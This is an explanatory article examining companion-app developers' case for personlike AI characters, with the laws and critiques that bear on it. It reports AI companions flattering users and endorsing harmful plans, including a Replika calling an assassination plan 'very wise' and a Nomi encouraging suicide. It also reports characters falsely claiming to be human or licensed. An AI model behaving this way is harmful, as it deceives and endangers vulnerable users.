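# Why companion-app developers say AI support needs a personlike character

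## What do the developers mean by a personlike AI, and who are they?

The main product of a companion app is an ongoing relationship or role-play with an AI character. The user talks by text or voice, often for months, to a character with a name, a personality and some record of earlier conversations. Replika, Nomi, Character.AI and the companions in xAI's Grok are well-known examples. People use them for company, romance, storytelling, practice at talking to others, and comfort on a bad day.

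Some companion-app developers argue that the comfort their apps provide depends on the AI's character. The disputed feature is personlike presentation, which means giving an AI the outward marks of a person, such as a name, a personality, a voice or body, memories and expressed feelings. This is different from claiming to be human. The narrator of a novel seems like a person without deceiving anyone, and an AI character can likewise have a favourite record and a bad mood while the app practises disclosure, which means telling users that they are talking to an AI.

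### The products and their leaders

Eugenia Kuyda founded Replika, the oldest of the four. She lost her best friend in a car accident in 2015 and began to code a chatbot meant to take his place, according to Rödder's *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*. The app came out in 2017. Kuyda stepped down as chief executive in early 2025 to start another company, Wabi, but remains an adviser. The entrepreneur Dmytro Klochko has led Replika since. In *AI isn’t the problem, it just forgot real life*, Klochko (2026) says Replika has over 40 million users, which appears to count everyone who ever signed up, not just current users. He writes that Replika builds "AI that cares", while other companies build "AI that thinks".

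In Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*, Alex Cardinell, who runs the companion app Nomi, says he has spoken with more than 10,000 of its users. He says the hardest problem left in the field is sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. He says language models affirm whatever users tell them because the models have no "internal concept of truth".

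Noam Shazeer co-founded Character.AI and led it until Google rehired him in 2024. Karandeep Anand, who had spent 15 years at Microsoft and six at Meta, became chief executive in June 2025, CNN reported. Character.AI hosts many characters, including language tutors, Disney figures and romantic partners. Users made many of them, and the characters' replies include written gestures and facial expressions. Anand, who took over while the company faced lawsuits over harm to minors, describes the product as entertainment. That description doesn't quite fit his own example, in which his five-year-old daughter comes home from school and tells a librarian character about her day.

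Elon Musk speaks for the newest of the four, the companions that his company xAI added to its Grok chatbot in July 2025. These animated 3D characters, including Ani, a goth anime girl, and Bad Rudy, move and change expression as they talk. A Social Media Today writer, who found the feature "pretty creepy", reported that sexual content becomes available once the user reaches a certain relationship level with the character.

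Developers use "personlike" to mean different things. Replika's leaders mainly mean a companion that knows the user and seems to care. Anand mostly means a role in a story, while xAI relies largely on a face, voice and body. An argument that holds for one of these products may therefore not hold for another.

### How an app makes a character

Every such character runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. The developer gives the model a persona, the named character that the AI keeps up in conversation, by placing written instructions before the chat that describe a name, temperament, backstory and way of talking. The app also keeps a memory, which is a store of facts about the user and past conversations. When a message arrives, the app sends the model the persona instructions, the stored facts that look relevant,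 the most recent part of the chat and the new message, then shows the user the model's continuation. It may also save new facts. For example, if the user mentions an exam on Tuesday, the app can save a note about it and send that note to the model on Friday, which lets the character ask about the exam.

Products differ in how they build the character. Replika combines its own language models with other companies' models and adds scripted dialogue. According to Replika, users can read, add and delete some memories in a tab, while a deeper layer draws on patterns across their whole conversation history. They can also rate replies with a thumbs up or down, and the company tells them that the ratings teach the character what they enjoy. People tend to enjoy agreement, so the ratings that adjust the character's warmth could also increase the sycophancy that worries Cardinell.

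A developer can remove either the persona instructions or the memory while keeping the other and the same underlying model. So it makes sense to ask which part helps users, and someone could in principle find out.

### One message, four replies

Suppose a user writes "I failed my exam". Here are four invented replies, each from a different design.

- A plain tool: "Most courses allow one resit. Check the registration deadline and ask to see your marked paper."
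- A warm assistant without a persona: "I'm sorry, that's a rough result to get. Would it help to talk it through, or shall we look at the resit rules?"
- A disclosed persona with memory, in an app that tells users it is an AI: "Oh no. Was this the chemistry one you stayed up for on Tuesday? I was really hoping it would go well. Have you told your sister yet?"
- A character that claims to be human: "I failed chemistry too, in my second year, and cried in the car park. I'm a real person, so believe me, it passes."

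Warmth, meaning language that expresses care, acceptance and interest in the user, doesn't require a character, since the assistant's reply already has it. The disclosed persona adds a speaker with hopes, a shared past and a push towards the sister, so a user who felt better after that reply could not tell which of these had helped. The only thing the car-park reply adds beyond this is an invented human life, presented to the user as real.

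Kuyda and Klochko defend giving an AI a persona while disclosing that it is an AI. Nomi, Character.AI and xAI also present their characters to the public as AI, so the developers' dispute with their critics is mostly about this design.

In practice, the two are harder to separate than in the example. CNN found a Character.AI character called "Therapist" that described itself as licensed in CBT (cognitive behavioural therapy), beside a disclaimer that it was neither a real person nor a licensed professional. The character spoke as in the car-park reply, even though the label disclosed the persona. Replika similarly warns users that its AI may sometimes claim to be sentient because it is trained to give replies that feel realistic, and that they should not take such claims as fact.

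Even the well-behaved persona says things that are literally false. "I was really hoping" implies that the AI can hope, but Replika tells its users that the AI has no thoughts, feelings or self-awareness. Klochko's "AI that cares" therefore has to mean an AI that acts in a caring way. The rest comes from projection, in which users attribute to the AI feelings and character that it does not have.

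### Three claims that interviews run together

When developers explain why their AI has a personality, they may be asserting any of the following:

- Users prefer an AI with a persona.
- A persona makes users open up and come back.
- Users cannot get the benefit without a persona.

Only the last is a claim that support requires a personlike presentation. Patients may prefer a sweetened medicine, and take it more regularly, even when the drug works just as well plain. A developer could reply that regular use is part of what makes treatment work, and that without a persona, users would not return for a second conversation and so would not benefit. That is a reasonable argument, but it treats the persona only as a way to bring people back, and anything else that brought them back would work equally well.

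Klochko's 40 million users are weak evidence of what people prefer, since many people try companion chatbots without becoming attached to them. Axios cites a survey by the researcher Walter Pasquarelli in which nearly 80% of Americans and Britons aged 18 to 34 reported some experience with chatbots for companionship. Fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI, and no other age group had a higher share. Some people also form companion-like relationships with general assistants such as ChatGPT, which were not designed for companionship, though their makers say such relationships are rare. Even rare cases mean that a bond does not strictly require a purpose-built persona, although a general assistant has a manner of its own and is hardly a plain tool.

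In discussing how users open up, Klochko quotes a Replika user whose "fear of judgement is absolutely gone". This is plausible, but it is unclear what the persona contributed. A tool without a persona wouldn't judge its user either, so the relief may come from the absence of a human listener.

Klochko weakens the claim that only a personlike AI would work when he mentions that researchers studied Replika because there was "nothing else to study". If so, they had no similar app without a persona to compare it with, and even good results cannot show what the persona contributed.

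Kuyda sometimes argues for a personlike character in a way that avoids the need for evidence. She said in *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that most companies use conversation as a means to an end, while Replika treats it as the end. If talking with the character is itself the benefit, then by definition nobody can have the benefit without the character. But this doesn't show whether the app will make a lonely person less lonely. Kuyda plainly believes it will, and her reasons depend on what a relationship can do that a tool cannot.

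### The dog, the therapist and disclosure

Rödder, a reporter who met Kuyda in San Francisco in October 2025, suggested that Kuyda wanted users to perceive their Replika as human. Kuyda disagreed, saying that Replika "doesn't need to pretend to be human", that it tells users it is an AI, and that people also have deep relationships with their dogs and cats. Earlier in the conversation, she had compared Replika to "a therapist, friend and partner all in one".

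The comparison with a dog is a good reply to the charge of deception, because nobody takes a dog for a person and the attachment is still real. It is a much weaker argument for personlike design. A dog gives comfort without conversation or a backstory, which if anything shows that company can help without most of the traits of a person. Most owners also believe, with some reason, that the dog is glad to see them, though they may project a good deal of personality onto it. A Replika user who trusts the company's own help page has to conclude that any gladness they see in the app is entirely their own projection.

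The comparison to a therapist presumably appeals to developers because therapy is a lopsided relationship that helps people. The client confides, the therapist mostly does not, and nobody calls it fake. But a therapist has training and answers to a licensing body, whereas Replika tells users that its AI is not a licensed mental health professional and is "still a tool". A therapist who also became a client's friend and partner would face serious discipline from the licensing body.

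Rödder also objected that people who replace friends with an AI may isolate themselves. Kuyda had compared the technology to a knife, which can kill somebody or make a salad, and Rödder pointed out that we learn to handle knives as children but get no such lessons with AI companions. Kuyda conceded that studies finding harm may be "partly right", and she placed the responsibility with the apps' founders, not their users.

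Telling users that a companion is software does not answer these worries. Sara Megan Kay, who has an AI husband named Jack, told Axios that most people who choose AI companionship "know exactly what we are getting into. We're lonely, not stupid." There is no reason to doubt her, but people who know this can still become emotionally dependent, meaning that they find it hard to reduce their reliance on the AI or that it crowds out other support.

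### What the law requires

Kuyda told Rödder that she does not like legal regulation of companions, and that "you can't just ban it". The main state laws in the United States allow adults to use companions with a personlike character, but restrict hiding the fact that the companion is an AI.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) includes personlike features in its definition of a companion chatbot, as one way such a system can meet a user's social needs. The law has applied since January 1, 2026. An operator must give adult users a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking that a human was replying, so the operator of an app that is obviously an AI may not have to give them one. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), part of that state's companion law, has no such condition. It requires operators to tell every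 user that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while it continues.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires similar notices. It also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, including when the user asks. That rule covers the car-park reply but not the disclosed persona. It also seems to allow an adult's companion to claim sentience, since something artificial could also be sentient. An Oregon law that takes effect the same day also requires disclosure, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*.

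Two laws signed in the autumn of 2026 restrict the persona a companion can present to minors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's on September 10 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*), and its main duties begin on July 1, 2027. *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires reasonable measures to keep a companion from telling a child that it is human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion, from simulating romantic interest, and from encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. Memory across conversations must stay off unless a parent turns it on, with somewhat looser terms for users aged 16 and 17.

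New York's second law is stricter and starts sooner, on January 1, 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), a companion may not suggest to anyone under 18 that it is human, alive or has human emotions. It also may not imply a personal relationship, offer personal opinions, or use personal matters that the user mentioned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. A companion could not lawfully send the disclosed persona's reply to a sixteen-year-old in New York who reports a failed exam, because the reply expresses hope and refers back to Tuesday.

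Adults in New York may still have all of this, but only after the operator has checked their age. The operator can rely on a user's own statement only if the user says they are a minor. When Rödder signed up for Replika, the app asked for an age but no proof. Kuyda said that demanding ID "would be crazy". The statute does not require government ID, since operators must offer at least one method that either avoids it or keeps the user anonymous to them. But if Replika still accepts users' stated ages without proof, it will have to change that for New York.

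It is unclear how much ordinary warmth the ban covers. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, asked in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The warm assistant in the example has no name, past or persona, but it still opens with "I'm sorry", which a strict reader could call a suggestion of human emotion.

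## Why does Replika's founder say a relationship helps where a tool does not?

For Kuyda, whether comforting words help depends mostly on who says them. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Friends, Real Relationships with Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's Founder & CEO*, recorded in early 2024, she argued that Replika had helped people in crisis because they could "hear these words from someone that they trust". She thought this mattered more than the quality of the language model. Put together from several interviews, her case has five steps:

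1. Many people have nobody who accepts them as they are.
2. Acceptance frees people to change for the better.
3. Accepting words have this effect when they come from someone the listener trusts.
4. Trust of that kind grows within a relationship.
5. An AI that is to help these people must therefore be something they can have a relationship with.

The conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because people can have relationships with things that are far from human. Kuyda still has to explain why the relationship needs a face, a name and a shared past.

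### Loneliness and acceptance

Kuyda grew up as an only child in 1990s Moscow and told The Cognitive Revolution in 2023 that she spent much of her childhood alone. In her twenties, a few friends showed her what it was like when somebody "truly accepts you for who you are", and she wanted to build something that would give others that experience. The users she describes include widowers, carers, disabled people, gay people who cannot come out where they live, and married people who feel they must always be strong.

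TBPN Digest's *Eugenia Kuyda on Replika's 12-year journey* (2025) reports her estimate that one in three American adults is severely lonely. Rana el Kaliouby, who interviewed Kuyda for Masters of Scale's *Replika is building your next friend*, cited an American Psychiatric Association poll in which one in three adults felt lonely every week. Weekly loneliness is a much milder condition, and many people who experience it have friends who accept them. But Kuyda's argument doesn't depend on the one-in-three figure, since even a few per cent of American adults would be millions of people.

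Kuyda takes her model of acceptance from Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who founded client-centred therapy. Rogers thought that people learn early which feelings lose them other people's approval, and then hide those feelings, even from themselves. A therapist who shows what Rogers called unconditional positive regard values clients whatever they reveal. Clients then have less to defend, so they can look at the hidden feelings and begin to change. Rogers also believed that people tend to grow in a healthy direction when nothing blocks them. Kuyda similarly told Masters of Scale that deep down "everyone is wired toward positive growth". Some male users tell her they love Replika because they have to be strong everywhere else, which closely fits Rogers's account of people hiding feelings to keep approval.

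But Rogers asked for more than acceptance. In a 1957 paper he listed six conditions for change in therapy, and one was that the therapist be genuine. An AI without feelings can't meet that condition. Rogers also required the client to perceive the therapist's regard at least a little, and Kuyda could argue that this perception alone produces the change. That would revise Rogers's theory, though, so she couldn't cite him in support of it.

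Accepting a person also differs from approving whatever the person proposes. In 2021 the nineteen-year-old Jaswant Chail told his Replika that he believed his purpose was to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. Clarke and Russell report in *My AI Girlfriend* that the chatbot called this "very wise". Within days, Chail took a crossbow and broke into Windsor Castle. A Rogerian therapist would have accepted Chail and his feelings without endorsing the plan. Kuyda makes the same distinction, saying that an AI should sometimes "politely refuse" and sometimes challenge its user. Her company has found it hard to train for this. In 2023 she said that Replika's answers had become too brief because the company had trained too heavily on feedback from users, who liked "shorter, sweeter messages".

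### Does trust need a relationship?

Kuyda calls the relationship "the entry point". Once it exists, users may listen when the AI suggests a kinder way to see themselves or nudges them to ring a friend. She recalled a press story about a man who had talked to his Replika for three years and began sending his friends unusually open, grateful texts. This part of the argument is plausible, since most people will take a suggestion to go for a walk better from a sister than from a phone notification.

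Comfort may not always need a shared history. Volunteers on crisis lines help callers they have never met, and callers trust them because of what a crisis line is. Replika relies on this too. Kuyda told Masters of Scale that when users talk of suicide or self-harm, the app refers them to hotlines and other experts because it "is not equipped to solve this". So when trusted words should matter most, the company sends the user from a familiar companion to a stranger. The stranger is trained and human, but then the user is helped by those qualities rather than by the relationship Kuyda credits.

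Some of Kuyda's favourite stories have the same difficulty. A day or two after Replika's launch in 2017, a nineteen-year-old wrote that she had intended to take her life and that talking to her Replika had changed her mind. Kuyda tells this as proof of what the format can do. Unless the young woman had been an early tester, she had been talking to it for two days at most. Strangers also opened up to the bot Kuyda had made from her dead friend Roman's text messages, although they had never known him.

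### Body, tone, memory and continuity

Kuyda has a reason for each of the main features of Replika's design, some better than others.

Kuyda said in 2023 that a personal AI needs to be a humanoid or at least have "some sort of an anthropomorphic form", because people have to see the thing they have a relationship with. In Replika, extra language models read the emotion in a chat so that the avatar can play a matching animation. But the avatar may not match what a user wants. El Kaliouby wanted a friend like Nancy Drew, the bookish girl detective from the novels, and got a blonde in a red bathing suit who soon sent a voice note about how intimate things felt. Kuyda answered that more realistic avatars would allow more nuance.

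Replika's founder told The Cognitive Revolution in 2024 that the leading models all sound like the same overly polite assistant asking "how can I help you?", and that people find it hard to connect with that. Nobody stops between queries to complain to it about their boss. According to TBPN Digest, she found the big labs' closed models unusable for this reason. The labs had put them through too much reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and the model learns to produce the ones they prefer. Open models such as Meta's Llama, which Replika could train itself, solved the problem.

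Kuyda also wants the AI to talk about its own feelings, because otherwise the user is "talking to a wall". *Beyond Human Bonds* (Dogruel, 2026) reports that the Replika users interviewed got emotional benefits without expecting the exchange to be mutual, so they seem to need this less than Kuyda thinks.

Memory is harder to engineer for a companion than for an assistant. An assistant can search its stored facts for whatever resembles the user's question, but a companion, like a friend, has to bring things up unasked. El Kaliouby opened her conversation with Kuyda by remembering that Kuyda's baby was about thirteen months old. Kuyda said this made a connection at once, whereas a question about a headache from half a year ago "would have been really weird". A companion therefore needs a second process that keeps checking which stored fact would be welcome now, and the result must not feel like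 surveillance. Still, good memory doesn't look like a precondition for a relationship, since Dogruel's twelve interviewees noticed Replika's memory faults and continued theirs, though this small group probably didn't include people who had quit over a forgetful Replika.

Kuyda makes her best case for continuity. When Replika moved its users to a much more capable model, she expected them to be grateful, but they asked where their Lucy or their John had gone. She told Masters of Scale that if someone told her one morning that her husband was now five times smarter, she would say "give me my regular husband back". The company learned to make such changes over weeks or months and to let people return to the version they had signed up with. In August 2025 it was still running a small model from 2020 for users who refused to switch, according to TBPN Digest's *Replika's Eugenia Kuyda on the GPT-4o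 deprecation backlash* (2025).

These protests are good evidence that users become attached to one particular character, but they don't show that the attachment is good for them. They also reveal a drawback that a tool doesn't have, since users can grieve when an update changes the character.

### How much of a person does it take?

In 2024 Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, told Kuyda that he could not feel anything for his Replika because he was always testing it. She was not surprised. She said that "Replika is a projection of a person" and that it works only for people who want a relationship. She compared it to her daughters' stuffed animals. Each girl loves her own and would not swap it for an identical one, but Kuyda feels nothing for them because she is too old for stuffed animals.

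This candid account of projection weakens the case for an elaborate persona. If users project most of the character out of need, the developer may have to supply very little, just as the stuffed animal has only a shape and two button eyes.

Before Replika, Kuyda's team tried out a simple chatbot for a bank in small Russian towns, and a woman who worked in a glass factory cried because, she said, "no one talks to me this way". She was moved by the wording of an assistant with which she had no real relationship. Replika began with mostly scripted dialogue, a model that picked from prewritten replies, and a text generator so poor that Kuyda likened it to a randomiser. People loved it anyway. New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams* describes its avatar at the time as "a cute egg".

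Kuyda concludes from this history that understanding people matters more than having the best model, which seems right. The history also suggests that a trusted relationship doesn't need a human-looking body, as her comparison with dogs and cats implied. ChatGPT has no face either, but when OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users' protests made the company restore it.

She could reply that even the egg had a name and a manner, and that a little persona is different from none. These stories don't rule that out, but they make it hard to argue that the lifelike face is what helps.

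### What she says to critics

Kuyda takes seriously the worry that companions will replace people. In her TED talk, *Can AI companions help heal loneliness?*, Kuyda (2025) said that companions could cure loneliness or be "humanity's final downfall". She hopes they will complement human relationships or serve as a stepping stone to them. According to TBPN Digest, she describes people who arrive in abusive relationships or without confidence, regain some confidence in the app, and then do better with other humans. She also describes couples who each use a Replika to practise talking to each other. She has also told of a husband who discovered that his wife was "cheating" with a Replika. The couple talked about what was missing and, by his account, repaired the marriage. Such cases surely exist, but a company hears about them more often than about users who stopped going out.

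Kuyda said in 2023 that an AI romance isn't bad as long as it brings the same companionship and long-term emotional benefit as a friendship. She expects attitudes to soften (Kahn, 2023, *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts*) and likes to compare AI companions with online dating, which people once hid and now don't. The comparison addresses only the embarrassment, because online dating, unlike an AI companion, is supposed to lead to two people meeting in person.

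Sara Megan Kay, who has an AI husband named Jack, found Replika in 2021 and now also uses other AI tools to talk to him and make pictures of him, Axios reports. She doubts that most people would choose AI over human connection. Her ability to recreate Jack in several companies' products suggests that she supplies much of his character herself.

In February 2023, Kuyda said about 40% of users wanted a romantic partner, but in October 2025 she told Rödder that only a small number used Replika that way. Use may have shifted after the company removed erotic role-play in 2023, but she didn't say so. She has also insisted that Replika never promoted itself as a sexual product, but Every's *Artificial Intimacy* describes paid advertisements that offered lonely men an AI girlfriend, while the company's website described an "empathetic friend".

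Kuyda agrees with her critics that a companion built to hold attention would leave people lonelier. She therefore wants users to pay by subscription, so that they are not the product, and perhaps one day by donations scaled to how much the AI helped. The AI's goal, in her view, should be a "human flourishing metric" that covers close relationships, purpose, health and financial stability. She prefers flourishing to happiness because someone in mourning can be unhappy and still be living well.

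Some evidence suggests that she means it. In 2023 the average active user sent 100 messages a day, and she said she wasn't proud of that. After 50 messages, Replika would act tired and stop awarding points, though it also invited the user to come back later and earn more. She said the company could have made tens of millions of dollars a month as an adult product but had chosen not to.

In early 2024, Replika mainly measured the share of conversations that made people feel better, and it also gave questionnaires to selected users. That share could be high even if users had fewer friends each year. Late that year, Kuyda was still describing the flourishing metric as something to create.

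Selling subscriptions means Replika doesn't have to serve advertisers, but its interests can still conflict with its users'. If a user makes friends and cancels, the app has succeeded by Kuyda's standard, but the company loses income. Rödder pointed out that Replika restricts sexual content only in the free version, which might tie people who want intimacy more closely to the app. Kuyda replied, "If it helps you feel better – why not?" In 2024 she described users' attachment as "an incredible competitive moat", because people in love with their Replika didn't leave for a rival, even one that some of them thought was better. She argued for the relationship because users need someone who acts in their interest, but the company has less reason to do that if users find it painful to leave.

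**Minors.** Kuyda has consistently said that companies should not experiment on children, who usually have other people around them and whose reactions to companions nobody yet understands. Replika is for adults only. She defended taking users' word for their age, telling Rödder that most of them are over 30, that storing identity documents is risky, and that Instagram doesn't ask for them either. In 2023, however, she had said that the largest group of users was aged 18 to 25, the group that a sixteen-year-old posing as an adult would probably join. When Rödder asked how she could rule out a death like that of Sewell Setzer, the teenager whose mother sued Character.AI, Kuyda knocked three times on the table and said, "We can't guarantee that."

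Replika's founder would leave regulation to the industry, working with researchers, because she thinks the technology moves too fast for governments and "what can regulation really do? It can ban things." Yet she also thinks advertising should be banned as a business model for AI companions, and it is hard to see who but a government could enforce that against an unwilling company. Italy's action against Replika is a counterexample to her claim that regulation can only ban things. Italian authorities fined the company in 2025, and she said the case was mainly about simple things such as an age gate, which Replika has had since 2023.

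China has gone further than anything Kuyda discussed with Rödder. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions* that the country's new rules aim to curb emotional dependence on chatbots. Such rules could threaten Kuyda's model, because the bond she thinks heals users can also turn into dependence.

### Replika's case since Kuyda

Replika's emphasis has changed under Dmytro Klochko. In 2023 Kuyda said that conversation was the product and needed no further purpose. Klochko now promises "conversations that lead somewhere real", such as those that lead someone to text a lost friend or take up a hobby again. As an example, he describes spending an evening discussing Fleetwood Mac's *Rumours* with his Replika, Lisa, and then going out to buy the record. The company similarly writes on its Welcome to the Jungle recruiting page that AIs "can push us outward, if we let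 them".

Kuyda had talked about nudges and flourishing before she left, so this changes the order of priorities more than the argument. It makes the claim easier to test, because texts to friends happen outside the app and someone could count them. But a plain reminder can also tell a user to text a friend, so Replika now has to show that people act on the suggestion more often when it comes from Lisa.

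Replika has become more personlike. Replika 2.0, the 2026 rebuild, has lifelike 3D avatars, natural voice, live video calls and a new memory system, according to Replika's fact sheet. The pseudonymous blogger The Cynical Nerd says it can also draw on a user's Gmail and Google Calendar, and objects that users can't choose which categories of data it absorbs. This follows Kuyda's early 2024 plan for one AI to be both companion and assistant. She asked who wouldn't want a perfect spouse to help with the job search too.

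By August 2025 she had changed her mind and predicted that AI for tasks and AI for company would be completely separate by 2030, with most people keeping one of each. Her new firm, Wabi, is on the task side. In October 2026 it opened a shared assistant that helps groups plan trips and make calendars, according to EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats*.

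## How do Nomi, Character.AI and xAI defend their characters?

Kuyda argues that lonely people need a relationship with someone who accepts them. Nomi's Alex Cardinell thinks that almost everyone, however many friends they have, has some part of life they can't talk to anybody about, and that an AI character can fill that gap.

Cardinell made his fullest case in *Meet Kevin's A.I. Friends*, a May 2024 episode of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, after the host Kevin Roose had spent a month with eighteen AI friends on six apps. Cardinell described several groups of users. Someone who has just realised that they may be gay can be lonely in that respect alone. Carers are another large group. The mother of Cardinell's partner developed dementia in her fifties, and although the family had plenty of friends, friends get worn out when every conversation is about the same loss. A user with stage-four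 cancer needed more support than the people around him could give day after day. Other users are widowed or divorced, and some just want to make up stories and have cancelled Netflix to do it.

These examples are more useful than statistics about loneliness because each one shows what is missing. That is mostly a listener who doesn't tire, gossip or judge, and any chatbot fits that description. Roose's co-host, Casey Newton, said that when he was fifteen and terrified of coming out, a bot he could casually send a couple of questions to would have been very useful, but he didn't ask for it to have a backstory.

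### Memory and emotional intelligence

Cardinell bases his case for something more than a plain chatbot on memory and what he calls EQ, or emotional intelligence. TechCrunch's *Nomi’s companion chatbots will now remember things* gives an example that combines the two, in which a user tells their Nomi about a rough day at work. Before replying, the model takes an extra step to select the relevant facts from its memory, including that the user doesn't get on with a certain colleague. The Nomi then asks whether that colleague is the problem and reminds the user how they handled earlier conflicts. Cardinell compares the selection step to human working memory, since people don't consider everything they remember at once.

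He mostly uses EQ to mean picking up what a message leaves out. A short reply may mean that something is wrong, or only that this user writes short replies. Earlier in the episode, Newton had shown how a character responds without this ability. He told Turing, a character Roose had made on the rival app Kindroid, that he had built an orphanage with his bare hands and was about to convert it into condos. Turing said it was proud of him. When told that Roose had spent a neighbour's medical fund on a trip to Hawaii, Turing replied that everyone has their moments.

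Users value memory. In Axios' *The AI boyfriend business is booming*, a woman who goes by Rainy says memory is key to her relationship with all 23 of her Nomis. She still goes out with friends and says she just watches less television.

But an assistant with no name or face could also remember the difficult colleague. A persona adds an invented life, and Newton doubted that this helps. When Turing described getting lost in Yosemite with Roose, Newton said that hearing about a trip that never happened could make him lonelier. He thought a coach would only need to remember what he had told it. When Roose was nervous before a talk, he texted his AI friends, got some generic encouragement and felt better, even though he knew no real friend had sent it. He didn't try this with a plain assistant, so his experience doesn't show whether the personas mattered.

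Roose also raised the objection that people shouldn't treat AI as human. Cardinell replied that humans are "nothing more than brains" run by neurons, and asked why it should matter who was on the other end if the user was better off. That fairly answers anyone who thinks comfort from a machine can't count. It also commits him to judging the persona by its results. By his reasoning, seeming human matters only if it makes users better off.

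Other critics object that the relationship is one-sided. TechCrunch's reporter found that her Nomi, Vanessa, always said she was fine and turned the conversation back to the reporter. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, told Axios that people might get worse at handling conflict if they met their need for relationships through entities with "no needs of their own". Cardinell says he sees the reverse, and described a depressed user in a loveless marriage who, with a Nomi's support, changed their diet, took up exercise again and lost about 30 pounds. This shows that one user gained motivation, but it doesn't address Raicu's worry about how people treat each other after years of such company.

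### Staying in character

Newton asked what a Nomi does when a user mentions self-harm. Cardinell said the company trusts the Nomi to judge, because it may remember whether the trouble is work stress or something worse, and because a user in that state doesn't want a scripted response. A friend, Cardinell said, might give the user a number to call or might just hug them. Newton objected that a friend is a human being who can notice when someone is making a plan. Cardinell then acknowledged that the app could display crisis resources outside the character's reply.

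If the app can do that, it can keep the persona and still refer users to a hotline. But more than a year later, Nomi still wasn't directing users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages, according to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, had asked the company about July to September 2025.

By then Nomi had been through a public dispute over suicide. Guo (2025) reported in *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself* that a Nomi girlfriend had encouraged Al Nowatzki to take his own life. Nowatzki, a podcaster who tests the limits of chatbots, was in no danger. He had first led her through an absurd plot, so he tried again with a new Nomi on default settings, and the same thing happened. He asked the company for a hard stop on the subject, or at least a hotline number. Customer support replied that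 the company didn't want to put "any censorship on our AI's language and thoughts". A company representative told Guo that blocking words has severe consequences, and that Nomi instead teaches its AI to care about the user and to have a "core prosocial motivation".

The support reply's objection to censorship only works if a Nomi is a speaker with thoughts that a filter would suppress. Nowatzki answered that the bots have no thoughts or feelings and that there is nothing wrong with censoring them. Meetali Jain, a lawyer in a lawsuit against Character.AI, said that what Nomi calls censorship is just guardrails. Jonathan May, who builds empathetic chatbots at the University of Southern California, called it irresponsible to ascribe a self to a model, and noted that Nomi advertises a companion "with memory and a soul".

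The critics are right about this, because the company trains the model, and training shapes what a Nomi says just as a filter does. The "natural prosocial instincts" the representative also mentioned result from the company's own decisions.

Cardinell's better argument concerns the user's speech. One user told him they had never told anyone about being abused as a child until they told their Nomi. A filter that cut off that conversation would be cruel. In Digital Trends' *Nomi is one of the most unsettling (and amazing) apps*, he says that nobody enters your bedroom to tell you how to interact with a human partner, and that a company shouldn't impose its moral opinions on private chats with an AI either. But a human partner can refuse or leave, and no company built them. A company can also let users talk about suicide while preventing the character from recommending it.

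Two months after Guo's report, the Sydney lecturer Raffaele Ciriello wrote in *AI companion chatbots incite sexual violence, self-harm, terrorism* (2025) that a Nomi he tested had encouraged suicide and violence against others. Nomi's maker answered that all major models are easy to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their limits), that he had probably tried to "gaslight" this one, and that several users credited their Nomi with saving their lives. The company had some reason to complain, since it received a detailed summary of the chat but no transcript. But jailbreaking doesn't explain Nowatzki's second test, in which he used the default settings and talked about despair, as a suicidal user would.

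Nomi has since made a partial concession. It told eSafety that it had seven staff, none of them dedicated to safety, and that a well-trained model learns to recognise distress by itself. After the period eSafety asked about, it added a hidden, permanent instruction to the "Boundaries" section of every Nomi, telling the character to reject encouragement of self-harm. This is roughly the kind of fixed rule Nowatzki had wanted, and a Nomi can presumably follow it without breaking character because it is listed among the character's own traits.

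In May 2026, Cardinell named sycophancy as the field's hardest problem. Nowatzki had made a similar criticism of his Nomi, calling it a "yes-and machine" that answers "Oh, great!" to everything, including suicide.

In 2024 Roose asked Cardinell why AI friends kept sending him love poems after he had told them they were only friends. Cardinell said that if developers train a model not to reject romantic advances, because they want users to feel loved, the model may start making advances of its own. Such training could also make a model more agreeable, as could Replika's thumbs-up ratings, so a company can't simply add warmth and remove sycophancy. This is a problem for suicidal users, who need both warmth and disagreement.

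### Shazeer's imaginary friends

Noam Shazeer spoke about lonely users from the start, but he never developed much of a theory about them. In The Washington Post's *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi* (2022), published soon after Character.AI opened to the public, he said that millions of people felt isolated or lonely or needed someone to talk to. His investors at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) were bolder. Their *Investing in Character.AI* (2023) quoted a user whom an AI had convinced not to drop out of high school, and suggested that loneliness might no longer have to be the human condition.

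In an April 2023 interview on the No Priors podcast, *Your AI Friends Have Awoken*, Shazeer explained why Character.AI needs so many characters. An assistant like Siri presents one persona to everyone, so it can't have opinions that might offend anyone. He recalled how broccoli farmers got angry when President George H. W. Bush said he didn't like broccoli. A persona that has to please everyone ends up boring, he argued, and people want something that feels human. If users can invent as many characters as they like, each character can have its own tastes, and users know roughly what to expect from it.

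This explains why users might prefer characters, but not why they would need them for support. Shazeer suggested that emotional support required little, saying that a dog is great at it despite its "pretty lousy linguistic capabilities". He also called emotional support a huge use of the app, mentioned people who had made a video game character their therapist, and said he would let users decide what the product was for.

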